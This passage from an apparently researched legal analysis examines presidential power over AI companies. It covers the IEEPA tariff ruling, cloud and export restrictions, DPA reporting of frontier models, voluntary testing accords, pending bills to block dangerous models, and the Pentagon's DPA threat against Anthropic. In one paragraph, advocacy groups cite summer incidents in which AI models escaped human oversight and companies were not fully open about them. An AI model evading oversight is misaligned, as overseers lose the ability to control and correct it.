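The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. The Court had used it to reject Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, although the law in that case let the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules. The three justices similarly thought Congress would not have handed over its taxing power in vague language. The government had said the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and related trade deals could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts treated those figures as a reason to demand clearer authorization. He also noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years.

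Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough without the major questions doctrine, and she repeated her objection to requiring special clarity from Congress. She multiplied IEEPA's nine verbs by its eleven kinds of dealing to get 99 possible presidential actions, only one of which would raise money on the government's reading. Gorsuch accused her of reading IEEPA much more narrowly than she had read the student loan law.

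The three justices who applied the doctrine did not fully agree on what it is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power from the executive, while Barrett sees it as a way to find a statute's most natural meaning and warned against using it to give a law less than its fair meaning. A company challenging an AI order might need Barrett's vote, so it would do better to show that the government misread the statute than to stress how much is at stake.

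The larger disagreement was over whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, argued that it should not, because Congress often delegates foreign policy powers broadly on purpose. He counted six justices who would not apply it there: the three dissenters and the three who reject the doctrine altogether. Roberts addressed only tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone, and did not decide whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers.

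Kavanaugh's count does not bind later courts, but it is a reasonable prediction. A company that challenged a ban on chip exports or foreign cloud customers would probably not find a majority willing to apply the major questions doctrine. That might not matter much, because IEEPA contains the words "prohibit" and "exportation", which clearly authorize a ban. The doctrine would be more useful against a novel domestic order, because all six justices who accept it, including the dissenters, have applied it to domestic programs.

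### The case for reading emergency powers broadly

Kavanaugh's dissent had historical support. In 1971 President Richard Nixon imposed a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. The government later defended it under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let presidents "regulate" importation, and an appeals court upheld it in 1975. Congress put the same phrase into IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh thought Congress would have chosen different words if it had wanted to exclude tariffs. Roberts replied that one limited decision by a specialized court did not settle the phrase's meaning, and that Nixon's surcharge had lasted less than five months.

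The dissent also objected that, under the majority's reading, a president can block every import from China but cannot charge a $1 tariff on one of them. Kavanaugh found this odd because a tariff is usually the milder measure and gives a negotiator something to adjust. In August 2025 Trump put extra tariffs on India for importing Russian oil. He reduced them in February 2026 after India, according to the government, committed to stop. A president limited to embargoes might have had to choose between doing nothing and imposing a far too severe embargo.

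This argument for flexibility is serious, and it applies to technology too. A president who can license some cloud services to a country has more to bargain with than one who can only ban them all. But IEEPA still allows that flexibility, because presidents can grant licenses, set conditions and change quotas. The majority removed only the power to collect money. Roberts quoted Justice Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," and revenue can tempt a president to keep an emergency going after the original reason has gone.

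Kavanaugh also relied on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). As part of the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, the president suspended Americans' claims against Iran in American courts. The Supreme Court acknowledged that neither IEEPA nor another statute specifically authorized this, but upheld it because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Kavanaugh thought the Court would almost certainly have decided the case differently under the major questions doctrine. Roberts called *Dames & Moore* an exceptionally narrow decision, but it remains the best precedent for a president who needs to stretch IEEPA to carry out an international agreement, possibly including one on AI.

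### Refunds and replacement tariffs

The government has struggled to refund the tariffs. More than 330,000 importers paid them, and by August 2026 the customs service had repaid over $115 billion, about 70 percent of the total (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*). Thousands of small importers had still received nothing, some because of technical errors in their claims and others because a third party had handled the import. The administration wants to limit refunds to importers that sued. Lawyers for a class action asked the trade court in November to order refunds for every importer that paid, and the government had until December 9 to respond.

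Trump replaced the tariffs almost immediately, first using Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to impose a 10 percent tariff on most imports. Section 122 caps such tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. On May 7 a divided panel of the trade court ruled against these tariffs too, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). The ruling had little immediate effect because the court blocked the tariffs only for the importers that had won, and an appeals court temporarily paused even that relief, as Cooley's *Trade Court Rejects Section 122 Tariffs, Appeal Pending* (2026) explains.

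The 150 days ran out on July 24. The administration had been preparing to use Section 301 of the same law, which allows tariffs on countries with unfair trade practices and has no similar time limit (Wiseman, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, 2026). It announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the day before the deadline (WTOP News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 2026). The rates were between 10 and 12.5 percent for most major trading partners (Accounting Today, *Trump rebuilds tariffs with new levies*, 2026).

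Kavanaugh had predicted this, writing that the majority had in essence found only that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box," since other laws might justify most of the same tariffs. He was largely right about the tariffs' survival, but the choice of law still mattered because Section 301 requires an investigation and consultation with the country concerned. A president cannot easily use it to raise a rate from 34 to 125 percent in a week. The case also shows why court review works better for tariffs than for chip exports. Hundreds of thousands of companies had paid the tariffs, many had no license to lose by suing, and a court could order refunds.

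### Cutting a foreign company off from American cloud computing

IEEPA would be well suited to a presidential order that Amazon, Microsoft and Google stop renting computing power to a Chinese AI developer. The president could declare a new emergency or use an existing one, such as the 2019 emergency over communications technology. The developer has an interest in its contracts and in any data it stores on American servers, and the act lets the president prohibit both the use of such property and dealings in it. Harrell pointed out that presidents have already used IEEPA to make cloud companies keep certain records.

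Unlike a company challenging a chip control, the developer could ask a court whether the Treasury or Commerce Department had acted arbitrarily, because Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from the APA but not those under IEEPA. The developer would probably still lose if the department had some evidence of a security threat. Brad Brooks-Rubin, a former State Department sanctions adviser who spoke alongside Harrell, expected most courts to keep deferring on national security even after *Loper Bright*. The informational materials exemption would help only if the developer could show that the order restricted publications or other protected material. Renting processors to train a model is a service and would be hard to describe as protected material.

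Enforcement might be a bigger problem than the law. Brooks-Rubin said that American sanctions do not directly bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A Chinese developer could therefore try to rent computing power from an American company's Malaysian subsidiary that owns its own data center. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses part of this gap under ECRA by requiring licenses for chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese companies. But that requirement applies when the chips are exported, whereas an IEEPA order can stop a service that has already begun.

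### Barring a lab from serving users in a named country

A president might instead order OpenAI and Anthropic to stop serving everyone in a particular country. The foreign interest is again easy to establish, because the users have accounts and often pay for them. It is harder to determine whether the order would restrict informational materials.

Model weights and model outputs raise different problems. Weights are a file of numbers that a user can copy and run. If a lab has published them for anyone to download, they resemble a book or a CD-ROM in some ways, because they already exist and contain information. The exemption applies whatever the format. The government could reply that people use weights as software and do not read them. The Treasury's sanctions regulations exclude software from the exemption if it is subject to BIS's export rules, but those rules generally do not cover published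 software. A court could go either way on published weights, and an order against them would achieve little once foreigners had copies.

Secret weights are a weaker case for the exemption, because a lab that sends them to one customer is supplying a valuable technology rather than publishing. The exemption also excludes some material whose export the government controls for national security reasons. That exclusion refers to an export law that Congress has replaced, so a court might have to decide how it applies to a new control under ECRA. The uncertainty would rarely matter, because the president could use ECRA to restrict the weights directly.

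It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a chatbot's outputs. An essay or image is plainly information once it exists, but the Treasury has long maintained that the exemption does not cover material that was "not fully created and in existence" when the parties made their deal. A chatbot creates its answer only after the user asks for it, so on this view the lab is selling a custom service, like a consultant who writes a report for a client in Iran.

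The TikTok rulings weaken that argument. Many of the videos that the two judges protected did not exist yet when Trump issued his order. The judges focused on the ban's effect on the flow of information, and the words "directly or indirectly" support that approach. But TikTok mostly carries messages between people, whereas a lab's model produces the answers itself. The more a model acts as an agent that writes software or operates a computer, the less its work looks like a publication.

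A president would therefore have a good chance of stopping sales of AI agents to foreign businesses, but a worse chance of stopping a chatbot from answering general questions. If an order did both, a court might block only the chatbot restriction. The lab could also argue that the order violated its freedom of speech, though courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Foreign users outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad, which might help American users who travel to the affected country or work with people there.

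### Stopping a domestic training run

Suppose a president orders an American lab with American employees and no foreign customers to stop training a model on its own chips in Texas. An order under IEEPA would face two basic objections, because the law requires that the threat come substantially from abroad and that a foreign party have an interest in the property.

Government lawyers could try to meet both by arguing that foreign spies would steal the finished model and that a foreign shareholder has an interest in the lab. "Any interest" is a broad phrase. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury used it to freeze the assets of several Islamic charities in the United States, on the theory that foreigners had an interest in them. But Harrell noted that courts then applied constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and seizures, and that the government has made little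 use of sanctions against Americans in recent years.

The charity cases also differ because the government said the money was going to foreign terrorist groups. Under ordinary corporate law, a shareholder in a lab does not own the lab's computers. If any foreign shareholder were enough for IEEPA to apply, the law would cover the internal decisions of most large American companies. Courts would have good reason to reject that reading even without the major questions doctrine, and six justices would probably apply that doctrine to a domestic order like this one. The order would also resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

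A narrower order that restricted only a foreign party's dealings with the lab might survive. For example, the president could bar a hostile government's investment fund from buying more of the lab, or stop the lab from sharing its results with a foreign partner. The president would need a different law, either existing or new, to stop the training run itself.

### How emergencies end

An emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president renews it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* explains. The president can also end it by proclamation, or Congress can end it with a joint resolution, which usually needs enough votes to override a veto. Presidents renew most emergencies year after year, and some experts consider the renewals a formality. By September 2025 presidents had declared 77 emergencies that relied on IEEPA, and 46 were still in force,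 according to Casey and Rennack. These emergencies typically last nearly a decade, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end an emergency declared under IEEPA. It had instead told presidents to use the law against additional targets. The tariffs met more resistance, and in April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, far short of a veto-proof majority. The National Emergencies Act is supposed to guarantee a prompt vote in each house by setting deadlines in calendar days. But in March the House had adopted a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count toward those deadlines.

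Kavanaugh argued in the tariff case that Congress has an easier remedy, since either house can refuse to fund an emergency program. In theory this avoids the veto, because spending requires new approval every year. But Congress usually funds many departments in one bill, so a house that wanted to stop one IEEPA order might have to risk a government shutdown. Refusing funds would also do little against an order that costs almost nothing to enforce, such as a ban on cloud services to one company.

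The main reform proposal would make emergencies expire after a short period unless Congress voted to approve them. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 version, the ARTICLE ONE Act, set the period at 30 days and would have required another vote for every annual renewal. The president could still act immediately in a crisis, but a simple majority in either house could then end the emergency by declining to approve it, and the president could not veto that decision.

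Lee's bill exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA. The best argument for that exemption is that it protects sanctions. Without it, with 46 emergencies in force, Congress would need to hold almost one renewal vote a week, and a missed deadline could release the assets of a terrorist group or a hostile government. Foreign leaders might also refuse to make concessions if they expected Congress to let the sanctions lapse. Brooks-Rubin warned that even deliberately ending some emergencies, such as those over terrorism, could cause serious diplomatic problems.

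But an exemption that broad would cover most of the orders that could affect AI companies. Congress could instead require approval only when an IEEPA order restricts what Americans may publish, build or sell within the United States, and leave ordinary sanctions on foreigners under the present system. It could also vote on long-standing sanctions programs as a group. Neither change would affect most decisions about chip exports, because presidents make them under ECRA, which requires no emergency.

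## Reporting and testing of frontier models, compulsory and voluntary

IEEPA probably does not let a president stop an American lab's training run, but the DPA may let a president require the lab to report it. Biden ordered such reporting under the DPA in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Trump administration has since asked labs for early access to their models, which they may legally refuse. Neither approach gave the government power to keep a dangerous model off the market. As of early December 2026, three major bills in Congress would each give that power to the Commerce Department.

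### The 2023 reporting requirement

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered AI issues ranging from civil rights to immigration. In one section, he directed the commerce secretary to use the DPA to collect continuing reports from private companies. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training runs, report who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of safety tests. In these tests, people try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help to build a biological weapon or find flaws in software. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

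The order set temporary thresholds:

- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.
- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the second threshold would contain about 50,000 H100 chips, if their speed is measured at 8-bit precision. At full speed, it would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month. The model threshold was high for its time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

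The White House said in January 2024 that developers had begun reporting. That September, BIS proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, and they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. A separate part of Biden's order relied on IEEPA to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

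BIS never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. He could do this without a comment period or a vote because the reporting duty rested on an executive order. But he left the DPA unchanged, so a president could make similar demands again as long as the act remains in force.

### Does a survey power cover continuing oversight?

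The DPA's survey power, section 4555 of Title 50, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." The president can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. Officials must first define the purpose of their inquiry and confirm that no agency already has adequate data.

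BIS had mostly used this power to study whether an industry could meet military needs. In 2011, for example, the Commerce Department was concerned about Chinese spying and made telecommunications companies answer questions about foreign equipment in their networks. These studies usually involved one questionnaire and ended with a report.

The DPA lets a president collect information to administer the act or to assess the industrial base that supports national defense. Critics of Biden's order argued that quarterly reports on safety tests were a different kind of activity. Congress had never told the Commerce Department to supervise AI models, and a survey with no end date can closely resemble supervision. The government's reading would also let a president indefinitely monitor almost any industry that sells to the military.

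The main reply relies on the DPA's definition of "national defense," which includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity" as well as military production. A model that can break into a power company's network fits that definition fairly easily. The survey provision also mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, which suit a continuing duty to report, and nothing in it limits the president to one questionnaire. BIS argued more narrowly in its proposed rule that the military would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know whether they were reliable and hard to steal.

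The government probably had the better argument for most of what it asked. Training plans, security measures and computing capacity are ordinary subjects for a study of an industrial base. The results of biological weapons tests on a consumer chatbot are further from military production, though still close to homeland security. The critics' argument would have been much stronger if BIS had used the answers to tell a lab to change or withhold a model, because section 4555 authorizes the government only to collect information.

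No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. A lab would have had an easier time in court than an exporter challenging a chip control, because Congress exempted DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from its provisions on court review. But section 4555 lets the president collect what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," and judges tend to read such words broadly. A lab would also have struggled to argue that a reporting duty for 15 companies raised a major question.

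### Requests in place of orders

The second Trump administration at first showed little interest in testing frontier models. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this a "remarkable shift" by officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

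In June, Trump signed an order that asks labs to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. These reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that added safety promises but set no deadlines. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

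The word "must" is misleading, because a company that hired no auditor would break a public promise without breaking the law. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding," and Faisal notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline.

A president needs little legal authority to make a request. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the separate order that gave the government its new term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. That order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), opens by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general, but no particular statute. That is enough to direct federal agencies, which work for the president, but would not be enough to compel a private company.

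Still, each of the six signatories has reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Nvidia needs export licenses from BIS, SpaceX depends heavily on federal contracts, and the labs want to sell their models to federal agencies. The Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with the DPA and designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Officials have this leverage when they ask for 30 days with a model, whether or not they mention it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) even describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach."

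If that description is right, the voluntary system gives labs less recourse to the courts than a compulsory one would. A lab can ask a court to review an order, but if it quietly delays a release at an official's request, there is no order to challenge. The lab could argue that the official had coerced it into silence, since the Supreme Court unanimously held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats of enforcement to suppress speech through private companies. But it would have to prove the threat, persuade a court that releasing a model counts as speech, and sue an administration whose goodwill it wanted.

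The voluntary approach also has advantages. The administration could begin without waiting for Congress, and can change the tests as models change. Companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator that could use the information to punish them, though opponents doubt they will share enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other organizations argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and said companies had not been fully open about them.

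### A threshold that many frontier models no longer reach

If a president revived Biden's reporting rule with its original threshold of 10^26 operations, the rule would miss many of the models it was meant to cover. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders could not have reliably determined which models exceeded the threshold.

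The threshold failed because developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, for example, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, far below the reporting line. Anthropic or its cloud suppliers might still have had to report their computing clusters, but those reports would not have shown what a model could do.

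Biden's order directed the commerce secretary to update the thresholds as needed, in either direction. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that month with Democrat Lori Trahan, keeps the figure of 10^26 and lets the regulator only raise it. Allowing only increases makes sense if the main worry is that cheaper computers will bring small companies under the law, but much less sense if the most dangerous models need less computation every year.

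The bill partly addresses the problem by counting the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could push some models over the threshold. It also applies its strictest duties to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But a company must also have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, and many duties apply only to those models. Congress could replace the computing threshold with one based on spending, which is harder to reduce through clever engineering, or on what a model can do in tests. Tests of ability would reflect the danger more closely, though someone would first have to know which models to test.

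### Who could block a model

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills as they stood in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan revised in November without Obernolte's formal support, would require the least of companies and set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release.

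The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest in regulating how models are developed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A statute like this could also give the government power over domestic training runs, which IEEPA probably does not. Courts would have little reason to apply the major questions doctrine, because Congress would have clearly authorized that power.

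In October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no license, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

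| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | When a court would step in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A Commerce Department official | Catastrophic risk | After the order, if the company sued |
| MONITOR Act | The new Commerce regulator | The model lacks approval | After a refusal, if the company sued |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | After the order, if the company sued |
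| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Before the model could be blocked |

The third column matters because vague grounds are easier to abuse. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An "imminent" risk is one that is "present or impending." Another test in the bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much more to judgment. An official could reasonably reach either answer for a model that would speed up both medical research and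 hacking.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say its emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," and they promise companies due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act's ordinary power to block a release for unacceptable danger depends on standards that the government has not yet written.

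A lab could normally challenge a blocking order in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. But Congress could exempt these orders from that act, as it did decisions under the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department uses to control chip exports. The July FRONTIER Act at least requires the regulator to take public comment when it makes rules. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants explicit guarantees for any restriction on a model, including disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would have to present an override to the president, who could veto it if he supported the restriction.

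### Acting first or persuading a judge first

The strongest reason to let an official act alone is speed. A model attacking other companies' computers could do great damage while lawyers prepared a case, and a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. The evidence might also be classified. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary power to halt models in such emergencies, although most of the bill's other measures would not start for 18 months. A separate bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360 reports in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

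Speed also helps an official who acts for bad reasons. A lab can lose its lead over competitors during a delay of a few weeks, even if a judge later rules that the delay was illegal. A president could hold back a model from a company that had criticized the administration, or quickly approve one from a company in which the president's family had invested. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and under the July FRONTIER Act the secretary would appoint the official in charge of AI security without a Senate vote. Requiring approval before release carries the greatest risk of this kind, because the government can stop a release by doing nothing, whereas an emergency order has to identify a danger.

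Requiring the government to go to court first, as Anthropic's draft does, would prevent many of these abuses. It would also suit Anthropic and its competitors, since the government would have to prove its case before they lost any sales. But judges would have to assess highly technical evidence, and by the time a risk was imminent enough to prove, a ruling might come too late. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill also would have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model's release if an independent verifier found it too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. By July, the bill instead let a Commerce official suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank.

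Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an official stop a model immediately for a short time and requiring a judge's approval to continue. Federal courts already issue temporary orders without hearing from the other side, and these normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. A similar rule would let the government respond to a real emergency but require an official with a weak case to defend it in public within two weeks. MONITOR would need a different safeguard, such as automatic approval after a deadline, though that would be dangerous if the regulator had too few staff to finish its tests.

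Staffing is a problem for all these plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed testing mandate can be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensed private verifiers because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and competing organizations might develop them sooner. Private testers would also make it harder for a president to dictate results, but this would be an advantage only if the labs could not dictate them instead. The July FRONTIER Act tries to prevent labs from doing so by barring any financial interest between a lab and its compliance auditor beyond payment for the work.

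These bills will expire unless Congress passes them before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control Congress after that, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Trump will still be able to veto any bill they pass. Until Congress enacts a law, a lab that refuses the government's 30-day review can legally release its model the same day.

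## The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its Claude model on the military's terms. Biden had used only the act's survey power, which makes companies answer questions. Hegseth appears to have had Title I in mind, which can make them accept work. He dropped the idea within four days in favor of a supply-chain-risk designation, so no court ruled on it. Title I would almost certainly have let the Pentagon get Claude ahead of other customers. It might also have let the Pentagon remove Anthropic's contract terms, but probably not force the company to retrain the model.

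### Four days in February

The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to drop the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the DPA to force it to adapt Claude to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Anthropic offered to change its usage policy but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of weapons that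 fire without human involvement.

Hegseth held that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions or object to individual operations. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic had questioned its partner Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied it. The Pentagon had few alternatives, because Claude was the only AI model then running on its classified systems. "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them," a defense official told Axios. Commanders have a real problem if they rely on a supplier that might withdraw its consent, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights.

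Amodei publicly rejected the demand on February 26. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that AI could combine records the government may lawfully buy into a detailed picture of any American's life, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance. He had told Hegseth that the two restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work.

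The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its work, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final say. On February 27 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon did not invoke the DPA.

### How Title I works

Section 4511 of Title 50 gives the president the powers over priority orders and allocation. It also lets the president make a company accept an unwanted contract after finding that the company can do the work. Agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but officials have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

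The Commerce Department's regulations govern priority orders for most industries. A supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one, depending on its rating, and may not give the government worse terms than comparable customers. It may refuse an order on several grounds, two of which matter most here:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment."
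- The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.

Commerce can override both. The 2012 executive order that delegates DPA powers also gives it the allocation power over most industrial products and services. The Pentagon can place priority orders itself, but for anything beyond that Hegseth would probably have needed Commerce's help or a new delegation from Trump. A president who supported the demand could have provided either immediately.

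The president must make two additional findings to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot be met in another way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order to one company for the military's own use would probably not require these findings.

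Willfully disobeying a Title I order carries a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same as refusing a DPA survey. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the prison term could deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The act protects companies from damages claims by customers whose orders they delay to comply. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days.

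### First place in the queue

If Anthropic were short of computing capacity during a military crisis and the Pentagon ordered it to process military requests first, the government could rely on the plain words of the Defense Production Act and decades of similar orders. Biden's reporting rule had already treated AI as part of the industrial base, which makes it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

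Anthropic could dispute practical details, such as whether it could deliver the requested capacity on time. It would have little basis for a First Amendment claim, because serving one customer before another does not change what the company says. The major questions doctrine would not help much either, since Congress expressly authorized this kind of order. A court would mainly decide whether the order promoted national defense, and the statute leaves most of that judgment to the president.

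But a priority order would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Unless Commerce directed otherwise, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's regular terms, so it would have received Claude sooner but with both restrictions still in place.

### The same model without its usage terms

Rozenshtein thought the government would most likely demand Anthropic's existing product under a different contract. The government would say that the product's weights and abilities were the same. If Anthropic refused because the Pentagon would not accept its regular terms, Commerce could override that ground for refusal. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets a president distribute services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he or she considers necessary.

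Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service. On this view, Claude without them is a product Anthropic does not sell to anyone, and the DPA does not clearly let a president order a company to make new products. A defense consultant suggested a related argument to Axios, that the Pentagon's version of Claude was custom-built software and not a commercial product whose delivery the act could speed up. But this argument could weaken Anthropic's case, because a company that already tailors its model for the government will find it harder to call another version a new product.

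Anthropic has a better reply in the history of the act. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, while the Pentagon already had Claude and objected only to the conditions. Congress also let the DPA's power to requisition property expire in 1953, so a court might hesitate to find a similar power in the word "allocate." But Commerce could amend its regulations, and the statute limits allocation to shortages only when a president controls the civilian market.

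Another provision of the DPA supports the government's position. It bars the government from using Title I to make anyone help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level official authorizes it. Congress evidently considered that companies might not want to work on certain weapons, and gave them only this limited protection. It wrote no similar provision for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

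The First Amendment would probably not decide the case. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously let Congress withhold funds from universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters. The schools opposed the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court held that hosting recruiters did not make them endorse it. The government could argue that supplying software is not an endorsement either. However, the schools could exclude recruiters if they gave up the funds, whereas Anthropic could face a criminal penalty for refusing a DPA order.

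A judge would therefore have to decide whether the restrictions are more like a price, which the parties can change without changing the product, or a feature of the product. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side had "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government. That seems right if a court considers only the statute, but a judge who also considered the absence of a shortage could easily rule for Anthropic.

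### A model retrained without safeguards

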